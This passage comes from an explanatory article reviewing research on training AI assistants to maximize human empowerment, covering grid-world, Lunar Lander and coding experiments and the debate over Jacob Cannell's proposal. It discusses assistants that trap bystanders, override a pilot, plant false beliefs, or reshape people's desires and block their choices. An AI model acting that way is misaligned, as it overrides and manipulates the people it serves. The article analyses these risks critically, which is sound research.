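Yang and colleagues summarize these results as a range of 27–96%, which combines 27–56% for empowerment maximization with 49–96% for goal inference. The difference between the objectives could easily be chance in the first two rows, but it is too large for that in the last two. An assistant that raised the user's empowerment was therefore no worse for bystanders than one that pursued the user's goal, and it was much better when the assistant had a lot of control over the grid.

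The two assistants differ most when they can freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant does so to stop movements it treats as interference. The calculation of user empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the empowerment-maximizing assistant gains less from freezing the bystander. If this hypothesis is right, the bystander's protection is a by-product of how the researchers estimated empowerment.

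The assistant could also harm the bystander without any special ability. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner. An assistant that did nothing would also count as disempowering this bystander, because the comparison is with a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident.

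The percentages are hard to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that helped and harmed bystanders equally often would score about 50%. The 27% in the last row means that the bystander did at least as well as with a random assistant in 73% of layouts. The rates also depend on the layouts, which the researchers generated with boxes next to the user so that there was something to fix. In a separate set of 110 layouts, where people had to collect a key before entering their goal, the empowerment-maximizing assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. The experiments show that helping one person can easily disempower another, but they can't show how often this would happen in a real home or office.

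Yang and colleagues used those 106 layouts to test a remedy, an assistant that maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. Yang and colleagues see no objective way to decide how much weight each person should get. They also say the method would be hard to apply with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know which actions each of them can take.

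### Protecting the last bit

A plain sum also lets the assistant take everything from one person if another gains enough. Suppose the user has 3 bits and the bystander has 1. An action that gives the user 2 more bits and leaves the bystander with none raises the sum from 4 to 5, so the assistant would take it. Heitzig and Potham designed their way of combining people's power to prevent this:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

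Each person contributes a penalty of $2^{-\xi I_h}$, and the robot tries to keep the total low. The penalty shrinks toward zero as a person gains power, so giving more to someone who already has a lot reduces the total only slightly. $\xi$ sets how averse the robot is to inequality. With $\xi = 1$, the value Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, the action in the example raises the total from 0.63 to 1.03, so the robot would reject it.

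At an inequality aversion of 2, a person with 1 bit adds 1/4 to the total penalty, and a person with none adds 1. Four people with 1 bit each have a total penalty of 1. If one of them loses that bit, that person alone adds 1 and the other three still add something however powerful they become, so no gain to the three can make up for the loss. With five people, though, the total starts at 5/4, and the robot would take one person's only bit if it could raise each of the other four above 2 bits. Protecting that person against a larger group requires a higher inequality aversion.

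The formula doesn't rule out other ways of treating people badly. Heitzig and Potham warn that their robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped people coordinate and raised their combined power. Their 2025 experiment included only one person, so it didn't test how the robot would divide power between people.

One proposal for an assistant with a single user is to use the formula as a limit. The assistant would pursue the user's goals but avoid any action that it expects to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. It would need a good reason to trap a bystander in a corner, though it would not have to free one who was already there.

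## Can an assistant help by raising human empowerment without knowing the person's goal?

An assistant that relies on goal inference estimates what a person wants and then helps them get it. A wrong estimate can do harm. For example, a robot that clears a path to one door may block the door the person wants to use. An assistant that raises human empowerment does not need this estimate, just as a robot that clears the whole hallway helps wherever the person is going. Since 2020, researchers have tried this approach with simulated people trapped in grids, with players landing a spacecraft in a computer game, and with programmers. The channel capacity that defines empowerment is hard to compute outside the smallest problems, so they mostly used substitutes, and their results depend partly on what those substitutes measure.

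### The first test with real users

Polani was one of the authors of the first test with real users. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants by reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight given to that estimate.

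In the first experiment, a simulated person heads for a goal square in a small grid, but there are blocks in the way that are too heavy for the person to move. The assistant can move the blocks and can see everything except the goal. It estimates the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different arrangements of person and blocks they lead to. For comparison, a second assistant uses goal inference. It keeps a list of candidate goals and updates their probabilities after each step the person takes. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each method and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. They left failures out of the average number of steps.

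| Assistant | Person boxed in at the centre | Person boxed in at a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them right | 100% (2.57 steps) | 100% (4.35 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% (3.30 steps) | 92% (4.51 steps) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% (2.27 steps) | 90% (4.35 steps) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.80 steps) | 100% (5.24 steps) |
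| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91 steps) | 100% (4.10 steps) |

With a short list that included the right goal, goal inference always succeeded and was faster than empowerment. With a long or wrong list, it failed about half the time at the centre, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. The person then stopped moving and waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at that moment would free the goal. A better goal-inference method might also treat waiting beside a block as a clue, so the 50% failure rate reflects this particular version as much as goal inference in general.

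Du and colleagues measured how widely a spacecraft's possible final positions are spread. From each state, they simulated 10 random sequences of actions and took the variance of the final positions. They used this measure because a spacecraft's position varies continuously, so its end states can't be counted, and because the existing ways of estimating empowerment were too slow for training alongside people.

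Variance can be high even when a person has no control over the outcome. Suppose a person can step one metre left or right. If they choose each direction equally often, their final position has a variance of 1 square metre, and they have 1 bit of empowerment. If a gust of wind instead pushes them one metre left or right at random, whatever they do, the variance is the same but they have no empowerment. A stronger gust would produce a higher variance than the free choice. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes noise that is weak and the same everywhere. Variance can also be higher when a person has fewer options, if those options are farther apart. Two reachable spots ten metres apart give a variance of 25 square metres and 1 bit of empowerment, while four spots in a row, one metre apart, give 1.25 square metres and 2 bits.

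They tested this measure in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program replaces the player's input when it calculates that another action is better by some margin. Each of 20 participants practised for 25 rounds, then played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, one trained with the variance bonus and one without. The participants did not know how the copilots differed, and the order varied. On average, they landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus-trained copilot and 17% with the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

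It is less clear that the players felt more in control. They rated their control of the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The only survey item with a significant difference after this correction was that the copilot made parts of the task easier. Participants' comments suggested that the copilot steadied and slowed the craft but gave them less control over moving left and right.

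Training also gave the copilots a lot of information about the goal. Both were rewarded for landing between the flags, although they weren't told where the flags were and had to infer it from the player's last 20 inputs. The variance bonus alone would discourage landing, because a craft near the ground has little room left to move. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. They also used the goal to choose the bonus's weight, by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and seeing which produced the most landings.

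### Learning by observation

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator and a list of the actions open to the person. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn by watching. They replaced empowerment with three measures of how much choice the agent being helped has. The first counts the states that agent could reach within a fixed number of steps. The second is the entropy, or unpredictability, of its state after those steps. The third is the entropy of its next action, which takes the least computation.

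They tested the measures in three simulated environments. Their assistants performed about as well as assistants trained directly on the other agent's reward, and sometimes better. In one grid, the assistant could stand on a switch to hold a door open so that the other agent could reach an apple. In a grid where the reward lay at the end of a narrow tunnel, an assistant with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because an agent inside a tunnel can reach few squares in the next few steps. With a longer horizon, the assistant got out of the way.

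The two entropy measures have a weakness similar to that of variance. Someone who slides on ice to one of two squares at random has 1 bit of choice but no empowerment. The entropy of the next action is also highest when a person is equally likely to take any action, so an assistant that maximized it would score higher with an indecisive person than with a decisive one.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used effective empowerment, the measure that Yang and colleagues later applied to bystanders. They trained neural networks to recognize which later states tend to follow from a given situation, one with the person's current action as an input and one without it. The assistant's reward is the difference between their scores, which shows how much the action matters. Taking the difference removes the effect of chance, but the result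 still depends on the person's habits. For example, someone who is certain to take the left of two open doors has 1 bit of empowerment but 0 bits of effective empowerment.

The newer method worked better than the older one in complicated settings. In Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, both methods did well, and the older one learned faster. With more blocks, up to ten, the newer method did much better, and the older one did worse than an assistant moving at random. Myers and colleagues also ran tests in Overcooked, a cooking game, where a program trained to imitate human players took the role of the person.

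| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The scores are the rewards each pair earned, and no real people took part. Effective empowerment scored highest in all three kitchens. The random assistant is a more useful comparison than the other two methods because it matched or beat them nearly everywhere. Effective empowerment scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant.

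Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment $\mathcal{E}$ and the average reward $\mathcal{J}$ that a person obtains:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action, and $e$ is the mathematical constant. The result holds when effective empowerment is measured far enough into the future and the person can eventually reach every state. Effective empowerment then sets a minimum for the average reward, but raising that minimum doesn't guarantee that the average reward goes up. The average is taken over goals spread evenly across all possible states, much like the assumption of random goals that Thorstad criticized in Turner's theorems.

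### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

A programmer who accepts a long block of suggested code often has to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stop before that part. When a programmer's next few words are easy to predict, typing them reveals little about how the program will turn out, so the programmer has little effective empowerment while typing them. If the assistant types them instead, the programmer's next action is more likely to be a real decision.

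Ellis and colleagues never calculate empowerment. They cut existing programs at random points and train the assistant on the longest stretch of the following text that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far and $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability that a language model gives to the next $i$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The threshold $\eta$ sets how predictable the text must be. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, each given the ones before it. The first three together have a probability of 0.81, and all four have a probability of 0.24. In the simulations $\eta$ was 0.32, which requires a probability above 0.80, so the assistant would learn to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

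Predictability is only a rough guide to which choices matter. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the action, so predictable text must have low effective empowerment, but unpredictable text may have low effective empowerment too. For example, the assistant would leave a variable's name to the programmer because it is hard to guess, even though the name usually doesn't affect what the program does. The assistant would also fill in a conventional step for a programmer who needs to do something unusual.

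In the simulations, a language model called Gemma played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Its success rate with the newly trained assistant was on average 192% higher than with an assistant trained on the same programs without the threshold. Gemma had also written the training programs, so the assistants had learned to predict this particular programmer. The new method still performed better when a different model played the programmer.

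Ellis and colleagues then ran a blind study in which 18 people tried their trained assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Of these, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the untrained one, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But the trained assistant made only 208 suggestions per person, against 333, and they were about half as long. Participants therefore accepted fewer suggestions in total from the assistant most of them preferred, roughly 17 each against 21. They may simply have liked shorter, rarer interruptions. This explanation can't be ruled out because the study didn't include an equally brief alternative.

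The study also used a much looser threshold, $\eta=4$, because people in a pilot preferred it. This threshold allows any text with a probability above 1/16, which leaves room for three 50/50 choices in a row. The assistant could therefore make some of the decisions itself.

### Would human empowerment be enough?

These assistants did small jobs with people nearby to judge the results. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, by the blogger Jacob Cannell (2022), proposed human empowerment as the main goal for an AI more capable than people. Nearly every long-term goal is easier to achieve with more power, so the best plans for very different goals begin in much the same way. Human values are complicated and change over time, and errors in a model of them would build up, but an AI that gives people power would help them with whatever they turn out to want. The "almost" in the title allows for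 short-term wants, such as a good meal, which Cannell would handle with a learned model of human values.

Cannell states that as a planner gives more weight to the distant future, the plans that maximize power converge on the plans that maximize what the person values. This is plausible for the beginning of a plan but not for the end. If a person were in the hallway from the earlier fork example, an assistant that maximized their empowerment would try to keep them there, since the hallway is worth 1.58 bits and each room is worth 0. Giving more weight to the distant future would not help, because even a person who cares only about the long run needs to choose a room.

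The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, made the same objection on a larger scale. People want power so that they can use it for things such as friendship, beauty and fun, and the AI would have a reason to stop them from using it up. Cannell replied that an AI that maximizes human empowerment in 2048 would have no reason to care how people use it in 2049. Byrnes accepted that this would solve the problem. However, the AI would still discourage any earlier choice that left people with fewer options in 2048. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer options for holidays, but people don't want an assistant that stands in the way of having children.

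Stephen Zhao, commenting on Cannell's post, pointed out that people sometimes give up options deliberately, as when tourists board a submarine or protesters have themselves tied to a tree. He cited the hovering copilot as evidence that an assistant might prevent this. Cannell answered that the copilot hovered because of a badly chosen weight and a very short game. He argued that landing would be the empowering choice if the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead. That is probably right, but the assistant would be landing to preserve options, so it would still resist a pilot who wanted to land somewhere with no way out. Zhao also doubted that anyone could choose the right horizon, since a short one is myopic and a long one would have people save their money forever. Cannell replied that much spending converts one kind of power into another, as when a submarine trip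 becomes a story to tell friends, but he conceded that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception.

Another commenter, JenniferRM, asked what the AI would do if someone decided to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell said that an AI maximizing only that person's empowerment would never favour that choice. He later argued that this counts in favour of the proposal, because any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide, for instance by removing the suffering behind it. Another commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries. The disagreement is partly about ethics, but it shows that the AI's goal would settle a question that many people think each person should decide.

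The AI might also change what people want. In the comments on Cannell's post, Charlie Steiner compared human values to rivers that all run into the same ocean. Steiner argued that an AI trying to make a person powerful would do best by turning them into someone who wants only power, whatever they wanted before. Byrnes asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone from one that spends it making them want power more. Cannell replied that a very capable AI could gather resources better than any person it had brainwashed, and that it would have to preserve the person's identity for the measure to mean anything. Steiner answered that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and change everything the constraint allowed.

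The strength of an assistant's incentive to change a person's desires depends on how empowerment is calculated. Channel capacity at a single moment does not depend on what the person wants, so changing their desires would not raise it. But Du, Franzmeyer and Myers all trained assistants to maximize a total over time, which is higher if the person never uses up their options. A sufficiently capable assistant therefore has a reason to make the person reluctant to use them up. Effective empowerment adds a more direct incentive because it depends on how the person actually behaves.

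One objection applies even if the person's desires stay the same. A commenter imagined an AI that forces someone to sit at a box, encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Their actions would have enormous influence, and channel capacity would be very high, but they could not steer events toward anything they wanted, or learn how to. The swapped lamps described earlier are a milder version, because a person can soon learn which button is which. Zhao concluded that human empowerment is not safe to maximize, however carefully one defines it.

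To answer the objections about what people want, Cannell adds a learned model of short-term values, a schedule for how much the future counts, and a strict definition of the people to be empowered. With these additions, his proposal has much the same form as Du and colleagues' reward, which combines an empowerment term with a term for what people want. Du and colleagues could set the relative weight of the two terms by counting successful landings, but someone building Cannell's AI would have no such count to use.
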